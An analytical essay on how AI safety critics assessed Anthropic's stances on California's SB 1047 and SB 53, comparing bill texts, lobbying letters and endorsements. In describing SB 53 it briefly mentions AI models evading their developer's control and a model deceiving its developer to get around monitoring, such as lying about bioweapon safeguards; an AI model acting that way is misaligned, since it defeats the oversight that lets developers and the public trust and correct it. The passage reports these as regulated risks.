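# How AI safety critics judged Anthropic's policy positions after SB 1047

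## SB 1047 and the standard for judging what Anthropic did next

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. The laws discussed here define frontier developers by computing power, spending or revenue. Anthropic tells the public, its recruits and its investors that it takes the dangers of AI more seriously than its rivals do. In 2023 it published the industry's first safety framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk as models improve, and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

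The safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and writers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help or a system that escapes human control. Some members want frontier development to stop, some want regulation, and some work at AI companies. Much of their debate takes place publicly, in a few forums and newsletters. Safety critics are members who publicly assess what AI companies do, whether favorably or unfavorably.

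Anthropic grew out of this community and still recruits from it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest funders of AI safety work, was an early investor. Some employees post on the same forums as the company's critics and sometimes reply to them. Many supporters had understood the company as a kind of bargain, in which it would take the risk of building models close to the frontier and use its influence to argue for safer policy. So when California's legislature took up a serious AI safety bill in 2024, people expected Anthropic to back it.

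### What the bill would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group from within the safety community, among the bill's outside sponsors and the trade association TechNet among its opponents. The text changed many times, and Anthropic's first public response addressed the 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

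That version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and very large modifications of such models. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that committed serious crimes with little human supervision. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

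SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, in effect a safety framework with legal force, before training began. The protocol had to describe tests, safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down. Complying with it had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The drafters specified that this did not mean certainty. Writing a protocol would still not have been enough, because the protocol had to meet this standard and the developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

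The bill also provided for pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the attorney general could sue a developer whose plan or testing fell short even if no harm had occurred, just as the state can fine a driver for speeding when nobody was hurt.

Finally, the bill would create a Board of Frontier Models inside California's Government Operations Agency to supervise a new Frontier Model Division. Developers would have to send the division a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 hire outside auditors every year. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have to check their customers' identities.

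### Two letters and a veto

On 23 July Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, under the subject line "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood, but accepted what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest with the public about it, and have some incentive to make it work. Anthropic disagreed with the bill about when the state may step in and who decides what goes into the plan.

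Anthropic based its case on how young the field is. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might well pick the wrong rules, and companies would then focus on obeying them. Anthropic preferred deterrence, in which companies would write and publish their own plans, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Dempsey gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. No court blames the manufacturer, because it could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty that the laptop maker does not.

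The argument is respectable, but liability deters a company only if it expects to survive the catastrophe and have enough money to pay for it. Neither is a safe assumption for the worst outcomes that the safety community worries about.

Under Anthropic's proposed changes, the state could still act before harm occurred if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a plan, made materially false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the state could not judge whether the plan was any good. In the letter, Anthropic also committed to supporting the bill if the legislature made *all* of the changes. If the legislature made only some, Anthropic "may or may not" support it.

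Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's proposed changes. In mid-August, as the bill went through the Appropriations Committee, he told Pluribus News that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic had asked for but did address its core concerns. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only after actual harm or when a threat was imminent. They also removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause.

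Amodei wrote the second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom, on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) said the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and judged that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though "we are not certain of this". Amodei praised the requirement that companies adopt a plan and tell the truth about it, and thought the liability rules would push them to make the plans effective. He worried about ambiguity in the audit provisions, under which a state agency could set binding requirements for private auditors. He also worried that the attorney general could still seek injunctions (court orders to stop or change a practice) before any harm occurred. He called the bill's burdens "likely to be manageable".

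Two other remarks in the letter are relevant to Anthropic's later conduct. Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time, which is an argument for state laws. He also warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted stronger incentives as well, through liability, insurance or private regulators.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but his main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while large systems would face stringent standards even for their most basic functions. Anthropic had not made this objection in either letter, and Amodei had counted it in the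 bill's favour that the threshold spared smaller companies. Newsom did call for adaptable rules, as Amodei had, but many others in the debate had done the same.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report shaped Wiener's next attempt, the narrower SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

### How much did Anthropic get?

One critic later concluded that the legislature had met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part, and had refused only a longer deadline for reporting safety incidents. If that is right, the August letter reflects badly on Anthropic, because a company that still wouldn't write "support" after getting most of what it asked for was probably never going to support the bill.

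The count is wrong, though. Dempsey's letter lists fifteen requests, six main ones and nine he called minor. The table compares them with the enrolled bill, the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Request in the July letter | Final bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Main requests** | | |
| Pre-harm enforcement only for missing plans, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Penalties only for actual harm or imminent threat, but injunctions for any violation | In part |
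| Quality of the safety plan as a factor in judging reasonable care | Present | In full |
| No Frontier Model Division | Division gone; the Board stays, and the Government Operations Agency takes over some powers | In part |
| No rules on uniform pricing | Gone | In full |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | Still there | Refused |
| Whistleblower protection only for false statements and breaches of the plan | Still covers any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
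| **Minor requests** | | |
| Looser rules on reproducible tests | Detailed test records due before release, no longer before training; outsiders must still be able to replicate the tests | In part |
| No obstacle to outside testing | Exception for training and reasonable evaluation | In full |
| No perjury or other criminal penalties | Gone | In full |
| No catch-all harm; an exclusion for military and intelligence work | Catch-all stays; no such exclusion in the definition | Refused |
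| A public, redacted plan instead of filings with the state | Public, redacted plan, plus filings with the attorney general | In part |
| No whistleblower duties involving contractors | Narrower, but still there | In part |
| Modified models count as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million and a computing threshold, without the 10% rule | In part |
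| Secure storage, not deletion, of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) as a remedy | Neither appears among the remedies | In part |
| 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Refused |

That makes four in full, seven in part and four refused. Several of the seven are judgement calls, and another reader could classify two or three of them differently. But the critic's tally is clearly wrong about the cloud-provider checks, and the error makes Anthropic look worse. The checks are in the final bill, and Amodei listed them in August among the points that the legislature had not addressed.

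But Anthropic's requests were not equally important. The limits on penalties and the end of the Frontier Model Division were central to its complaint, and it largely won both. On penalties, the legislature went further than Anthropic had asked, since a developer that simply failed to publish a plan would face an injunction but no civil penalty unless there was also harm or an imminent threat. So the critic's larger point, that Anthropic got most of what it cared about and still withheld its full support, has some merit. Amodei's "halfway" is about right as a count of the requests met, but it slightly understates Anthropic's influence. Still, Anthropic did not break its July promise, which applied only if all its requests were met.

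### The verdicts of the time

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, attacked the July letter on both substance and procedure. He told the news site Vox that Anthropic was trying to gut the state regulator and block enforcement until after a catastrophe, which he compared to banning the drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. He also said Anthropic had drafted amendments that fell within the remit of every committee in the legislature, so that each would get another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move".

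The charge about substance is mostly fair as a description of the letter. It overlooks the three cases in which Anthropic would have let the state act early, but the state could not have enforced a safety standard in any of them. The procedural charge is harder to assess. Anthropic's requests covered labour law, pricing, cloud computing and the powers of state agencies. That range is consistent with trying to stall the bill, but also with wanting those parts removed. Wiener adopted many of the requests, and the bill still passed both houses within six weeks of the letter. Any attempt to stall it therefore failed, but that is little evidence of whether Anthropic was trying to.

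An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill as then written could make America less competitive, and that the company wanted to refocus it on frontier safety and away from approaches too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In the August letter, Amodei partly blamed the bill's proponents for the opposition, saying they had underrated the danger of burdensome rules until very late. Critics answered that much of the opposition came from a venture capital campaign that would have fought any bill.

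Forum commenters judged Anthropic more harshly than newspapers did. One asked for the best defence of the July letter, which they said seemed to undermine Anthropic's reason for existing, and added that nobody in the safety community had yet offered one. Another replied that Anthropic's policy advocacy was bad, and worse in private than in public, but admitted that the people who said so would not go on the record. A third complained that Anthropic had joined TechNet while TechNet was fighting the bill.

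In a separate discussion, one commenter defended the letter with a good-faith reading. The new agency might give bad guidance, in which case it could be better to rely on the judgement of companies that have money to lose from a catastrophe. Someone replied that bad guidance would not stop a careful company from doing more, so even a 20–40% chance of useful guidance probably made the agency worth having. This exchange is more useful than most of what people wrote about the letter, because both sides were arguing about what the agency would do. The first commenter also pointed out that Anthropic was perhaps better placed than any rival to comply with SB 1047 and might have gained from it commercially, which makes plain self-interest a less convincing explanation for the letter.

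The August letter got a warmer reception, at least in the trade press. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) took it as an endorsement with reservations. The critic who tallied the requests objected that Anthropic wanted to give exactly this impression. Letters of support in Sacramento carry the word "support" in the subject line, and the governor's staff sort them accordingly. Anthropic knew the convention, since its July letter followed it, but the August letter's subject line has only the bill number and Wiener's name. The critic still conceded that the letter did more good than silence would have, because a frontier developer's willingness to accept the bill made it harder to believe predictions that the bill would ruin the industry. The critic also acknowledged that most of Anthropic's competitors had behaved worse.

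The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the bill its closest reading in *Guide to SB 1047*. He credited Anthropic with many of the last amendments and sorted the changes by effect, which few others did. He thought some were strict improvements and others were compromises that weakened the bill's protections somewhat to meet objections. He still thought the result was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

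Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. When it endorsed SB 53 the following year, it said "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. This criticism is hard to reconcile with the August letter, in which Amodei praised the amended bill for leaving the details of each safety plan to the company. It fits the July version better, although even the final version required a shutdown capability and yearly audits.

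### Four questions for any assessment

People who had watched all this came to Anthropic's next positions with an opinion of the company already formed, some with their trust intact and some without it. That makes their later verdicts difficult to read. When a safety critic praises or condemns something Anthropic supports, is the critic judging the measure or the company? Four questions help to tell the two apart:

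1. Does the critic explain what the measure would actually do?
2. Is the critic's benchmark independent of who supports the measure?
3. Does the critic estimate what Anthropic's support, or its absence, changed?
4. Does the critic count the evidence that points the other way?

An assessment that meets these conditions judges a position on the merits. None of the people quoted above proposed this test or agreed to it. Because it tests only how someone reached a verdict, a two-line forum comment that fails it may still be correct.

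In the 2024 material, Mowshowitz does very well on the first question. The critic with the tally does worse, because that critic also claimed that Anthropic opposed any pre-harm enforcement and wanted the whistleblower protections removed, when Dempsey had asked for narrower versions of both. Tegmark's comparison with drug trials easily passes the second question, because it would apply just as well to the same letter from Google, whether or not the analogy is sound. A benchmark such as "what a company that truly cared about safety would do" is less fixed, because the critic can raise it whenever Anthropic meets it.

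The third question is much the hardest, and few people attempted it. Anthropic plainly changed the text of SB 1047, but it is harder to know whether a clear letter of support in August would have changed Newsom's mind. He based his veto on a point Anthropic had not raised, which suggests that the letter would not have changed it, though governors do not always publish all their reasons. Honest critics can give a range or say that they don't know. Their judgment is unsound if they treat Anthropic's support as decisive or worthless depending on whether they approve of it.

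The critic with the tally does better on the fourth point than one might expect, because they granted that the August letter helped and that rivals behaved worse. But counting contrary evidence means letting it affect the verdict, and a passing concession may not do that.

Critics can fail the test as a whole in two ways. The first is credit by default, where a critic assumes a bill is good because Anthropic supports it and has a reputation for being responsible. The second is blame by default, where a critic reasons that Anthropic watered down SB 1047, so whatever it supports now must be toothless or a trick. Blame by default can pass for rigour because it sounds sceptical, but it doesn't require reading the bill either.

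To show that a critic gives Anthropic credit by default, one needs a favourable verdict and some sign that the critic reached it because of the company's reputation. Silence is not enough. A critic who attacked the July letter may say nothing about a later position that they ought to like or hate because they now trust the company. But they may also know nothing about the subject, be busy with another bill, or see no point in writing a post to say that a company did what it should. People complain in public far more readily than they approve.

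The test also doesn't require anyone to disregard Anthropic's conduct in 2024. A company's record is good evidence of whether it will keep a promise, or whether it tells legislators in private what it tells the public. But it is very poor evidence of what a clause in a bill would do, because the clause's effect doesn't depend on who lobbied for it.

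## The endorsement of California's SB 53

According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the text of SB 53 that Senator Wiener put forward in February 2025 was largely a whistleblower measure. In July, after Newsom's expert group had published its report, Wiener expanded the bill into a set of transparency rules, which make developers publish plans, test results and incidents but don't set how safe a model must be. The legislature then narrowed the bill in two rounds of amendments, the last on 5 September. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, the legislature passed it on the 13th, and Newsom signed it on the 29th.

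### What the law requires

As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. That group includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

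The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

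A large developer's main duty under SB 53 is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous models, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The legislature set no standard for any of these topics. A developer can set very high thresholds and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it describes them in the framework and follows it. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

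Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it. A smaller frontier developer's report needs little more than basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Companies already publish system cards with new models, describing what each model can do and how they tested it. These cards meet the requirement if they contain this information.

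Those reports cover only released models. A model can be dangerous earlier, while a company's own staff are using it, so large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The short list of incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a company would not have to report under this law that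 a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model.

SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if it causes no harm. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called this requirement a world first and gave the example of a developer that catches a system lying, during routine testing, about how well the safeguards against bioweapons work.

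The whistleblower rules are narrow, but one investigation overstated how narrow they are. They protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the new law, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

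The San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reported that these employees have no protection until someone has been hurt, unless they can predict a catastrophe. Its reporter seems to have mistaken the list of incidents that companies must report for a list of what employees may disclose. A risk can be of future harm, and "reasonable cause to believe" requires much less than proof. Older California law also protects every employee who reports a breach of any law, as the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, pointed out in *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, and that now includes breaches of SB 53. But the Public Press is right that the legislature dropped contractors, advisers and board members from the bill's protections. The new rules also don't protect an ordinary engineer who reports something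 dangerous but legal.

Only the attorney general can sue over the transparency rules, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fine for breaching them.

### What became of SB 1047

The table sets the law beside the final version of SB 1047.

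| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required; the developer chooses the content and must follow it |
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Prohibited | No rule |
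| Shutdown capability | Required | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and some contractors | Employees with safety duties |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Required | None |
| State body | A new Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| State action before harm | Injunctions for any violation; fines only for an imminent threat | Fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents or a breach of the framework |
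| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| New liability for a catastrophe | Yes | None |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on almost every point of comparison. Legislative staff called its enforcement "much more lenient" in their analysis for the 11 September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The exception is enforcement before harm occurs. The final version of SB 1047 allowed fines only if there was harm or an imminent threat, whereas under SB 53 a company can be fined for ignoring its own safety framework. But the fine is small, and the chapter that SB 53 adds to California law gives the attorney general no express power to halt a release.

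This design closely resembles the one Anthropic requested in July 2024, with penalties for a missing, broken or misrepresented plan but no official judgement of the plan's quality. SB 53 also matches the company's requests for a 15-day reporting deadline, no checks on cloud customers, no new regulator and no whistleblower duties involving contractors.

The main omission from SB 53 is liability, which was central to Anthropic's argument in 2024. Without it, the law only partly solves the problem Amodei had raised with Newsom, that companies could declare very weak practices. A company must now follow whatever practices it declares, but if those are weak, it still has little to fear under this law except public disapproval. Anthropic did not mention liability when it endorsed the bill.

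### The late amendments

The bill that Anthropic endorsed was also weaker than the July version. On 27 August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry before a vote in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 August, by 11 votes to 1. The California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025) shows that the new wording was added to the bill on 2 September and that further amendments followed on 5 September.

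The first round removed a requirement that large developers, from 2030, hire an outside auditor to check that they were following their own frameworks. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, dated the change to 29 August and called the remaining enforcement more "trust" than "verify". Without auditors, the state would depend on someone inside the company speaking up. The same round raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

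The legislature narrowed the whistleblower protections later. Between the two rounds of changes, Transformer still described contractors and outside collaborators as protected, and the Public Press traced the narrower wording to the amendments of 2 to 5 September. The two changes compound each other, because the legislature removed the outside checkers and then reduced the number of insiders who could safely report a problem.

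The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed about a dozen changes since July, made "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. Risk assessments of internal models moved from public reports to confidential summaries. The attorney general lost the power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations to the legislature. The ban on false statements gained an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. The 15-day deadline predates these changes, since trade groups complained about it in a letter of 12 July.

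The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for these changes, and reported no document in which Anthropic requested any of them. Wiener told its reporter that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but withheld any direct communications with Wiener and his staff, as the law permits.

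A spokesman for Wiener said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" with the bill before supporting it. Wiener's staff also acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade association that a critic had faulted Anthropic for joining in 2024. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team about the whistleblower rules because they feared for their trade secrets and public image.

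"Technical assistance" could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting an amendment. Anthropic's 2024 letter shows that it disliked whistleblower duties involving contractors, which is a reason to wonder whether it had a role in that cut, but plenty of other companies disliked them too. The web address of a Politico story about the September amendments contains the words "apparent input from OpenAI, others", which proves little but points first to a different company. No direct evidence supports the accusation that Anthropic helped weaken the bill and then collected praise for supporting it, but the public record doesn't rule it out. Anthropic could settle much of the matter by publishing what it sent to Wiener's office.

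### Anthropic's case for the bill

Anthropic gave three main reasons for its endorsement. It preferred a federal law, but said powerful AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington". It preferred disclosure to the technical mandates it associated with SB 1047. It also worried that, as models grew more powerful, competition might put companies under more pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and argued that a legal duty on all of them would remove the advantage of doing so.

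The argument about competition is the best of the three. It explains why the bill could be useful even though, as Anthropic wrote, its requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If every company already follows a practice, requiring it changes nothing today, but the law gives companies a stronger reason to keep a practice they could otherwise drop. Anthropic's description was also generous to the industry, since the legislature found in the enacted text that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

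A forum writer who had published an annotated guide to the July version assessed which companies would have to change. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta already had safety policies that met many of the requirements. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft that met a few, and it generally did not publish reports on its models. If so, the bill would make xAI catch up, tighten the other companies' policies somewhat and make it harder for any company to weaken its policy later. Those are real benefits. The bill required little of Anthropic, which is relevant to the company's motives for endorsing it but not to whether it was worth passing.

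Amodei made the same case to a San Francisco public broadcaster, KQED (2025). He said Anthropic "actually already does" the required safety testing, and argued that if Anthropic could do it while growing fast and making a profit, so could other large companies. He also liked the exemption for small companies, because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

Anthropic also suggested three ways to build on the bill. It was concerned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models. It thought developers should give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

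The last suggestion is odd, because the recent amendments had removed the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage. Anthropic also praised the bill for putting into practice the expert group's principle of "trust but verify", ten days after the Appropriations Committee had removed the main means of verifying. Its announcement did not mention any of these changes or call for the audits to return.

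None of that makes the endorsement wrong. A supporter who publicly lists what a bill has lost, days before the final votes, may help its opponents. But Anthropic made three other suggestions and could have made a fourth.

### How advocates judged the bill

The safety community mostly supported SB 53, but few of its members claimed it did much. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" and explained that it required transparency where the earlier bill would have required specific controls. The group thought this change gave the bill a better chance of becoming law.

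Encode AI had announced the July version as a way to "level the playing field" by turning voluntary promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Anthropic made much the same argument two months later. Gandhi also defended the narrower whistleblower rules. He told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that Encode took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. This defense is surprising from a sponsor, and it suggests that the bill's own backers did not object to at least some of the narrowing.

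The Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). It also matched the expert group report's recommendations on published safety plans, test results, incident reports and whistleblowers to sections of the bill. Part of the letter described an earlier version of the bill, which let the attorney general adjust the law's coverage.

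Other supporters were more impatient with the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, applauded the legislature but said in the press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

The committee's list of registered supporters includes Anthropic, but also the Future of Life Institute, whose president had accused Anthropic of trying to gut SB 1047. It also includes AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project, which scrutinise AI companies, and Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which work on the risks of advanced AI. These organisations did not need to rely on Anthropic's reputation to decide that the bill was worth supporting. Most of them were already on the list that the Senate's staff verified on 9 September, which did not include Anthropic.

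The committee's staff warned that some groups on the list of supporters might not have had time to reconsider after the latest amendments, and the warning fit at least two of them. Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, are listed as supporters, but both later told the San Francisco Public Press that they were unhappy with the final whistleblower rules. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 turned out to be the only AI safety law California ever signed, it was "nowhere near good enough".

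The best argument about the substance of SB 53 took place on a forum before the bill was amended. The annotated guide's author thought it was close to the strongest regulation that people could be confident would do good. Regulators can tell a restaurant how to store food because everyone understands food poisoning, but nobody yet has a checklist for making an advanced AI system safe. The author therefore thought the state should find out what companies are doing and write stricter rules when it knows more. The author added that airlines already have to write safety plans and have outsiders audit them, and that crayon makers have to publish safety tests.

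A commenter thought the bill might do harm by discouraging lawmakers from requiring audits sooner. Its own audits would not start until 2030, by which time the danger might have arrived. The author replied that other states and Congress could still act earlier. The commenter also expected companies to choose lenient auditors. The author answered that the bill made negligent auditors liable, although the fine was probably too low.

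Weeks later, the bill no longer required audits. This removed the risk that a late audit rule would crowd out an earlier one, but it also removed one of the four provisions the author had considered most important. The argument for learning first and regulating later still holds without audits, but it is weaker, because if nobody independent checks companies' reports, the state may spend several years learning only what companies choose to disclose.

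Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he doubted mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more, but added that the bill could still be worth doing. Even lukewarm support from a critic of SB 1047 is a fair indication of how much the legislation had changed since 2024.

### How much difference the endorsement made

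Commentary on the endorsement itself was much briefer. The Center for AI Safety mentioned it in one sentence without judging it. KQED called it a big win for Wiener and said it might help persuade Newsom. Wiener effusively told the station that it could be hard to predict where AI companies would come down on safety issues, but "never Anthropic."

Wiener's remark was historically wrong, as the argument over Anthropic's August letter on his earlier bill had shown. He was thanking an ally in the last week of a legislative session, so the remark shouldn't be treated as a considered assessment or as evidence of Anthropic's consistency.

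The strongest point in the endorsement's favour is that Anthropic was the first large AI company to give one. On 11 August, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". Two new political funds, one backed by Meta and the other by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder, had formed to fight AI regulation. Anthropic's explicit support therefore mattered more than it would have in an industry friendlier to regulation.

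The endorsement came very late, though. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 37 votes to 0, and the privacy committee had approved the July version by 10 to 0. The final text was complete by 8 September. That day, as the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records, the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee for one more hearing, and the committee approved it on the 11th by 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it on the 12th by 45 to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' provisional count. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on the 13th by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

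The endorsement changed nothing in the bill's text, and with margins like these it is very unlikely to have decided a vote. It did make it easier for Governor Newsom to sign, because he had vetoed the last bill after a fierce industry campaign and Anthropic, a San Francisco company, said it could accept this one. But he had plenty of other reasons to sign. His own experts had written the report behind the bill, and the liability provisions that had caused most of the trouble in 2024 were gone.

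Before the endorsement, Ball put the chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of September at about 75%. Newsom had until mid-October to decide, so the chance that he would sign at all was presumably somewhat higher. If Ball was right, Anthropic's endorsement could have raised the bill's chance of becoming law by at most 25 percentage points, and probably raised it by only a few. This is one person's guess, and he may already have expected Anthropic to support the bill. Still, anyone who calls the endorsement decisive needs to explain why a well-informed critic of SB 1047 already thought SB 53 would probably become law.

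When Wiener's staff compiled reactions after the bill passed, they quoted eight supporters, including a founder of several technology start-ups, the head of AI at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Russell, but did not mention Anthropic's endorsement. The omission means little by itself, because politicians have many reasons to feature professors and founders ahead of a company that the law regulates, but it does not support the idea that Anthropic's endorsement got the bill passed.

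The timing has an innocent explanation. The last amendments came on a Friday and Anthropic endorsed the bill the following Monday, as one would expect if it had learned from 2024 to wait for the final text. But according to the Public Press, Wiener had written to several AI companies in July asking for suggestions to improve the bill. If Anthropic had publicly backed the July version, which included audits, he could have cited its support in response to the companies that wanted them removed. Anthropic may have argued for the audits in private, but neither it nor Wiener has said so. The endorsement was good and probably made a small difference, but an earlier one could have done more, and for a better bill.

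### The law since January 2026

Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. The framework describes the company's tiered model testing and its safeguards for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. It also covers the security of model weights and incident handling.

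When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as an example of the frameworks that the law would make binding. But in December it published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained that the new framework would serve for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy", which could go beyond the law or differ from it.

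A company that can be fined for breaking a promise will promise less, so there is good reason to keep an ambitious voluntary policy separate from the legal one. But the split also means that, on Anthropic's own account, the state can't fine it merely for failing to follow the RSP, so its best-known safety commitments are about as voluntary as they were before. The ban on false statements offers some protection, since it covers any materially misleading statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. Anthropic could not claim to be following the RSP while ignoring it, but it could change the RSP without giving the justification that the law requires for changes to a framework.

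In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures companies can't abandon their safety commitments "quietly". The claim is accurate only with the word "quietly", because the law lets a company drop a commitment from its framework if it does so publicly and gives a reason.

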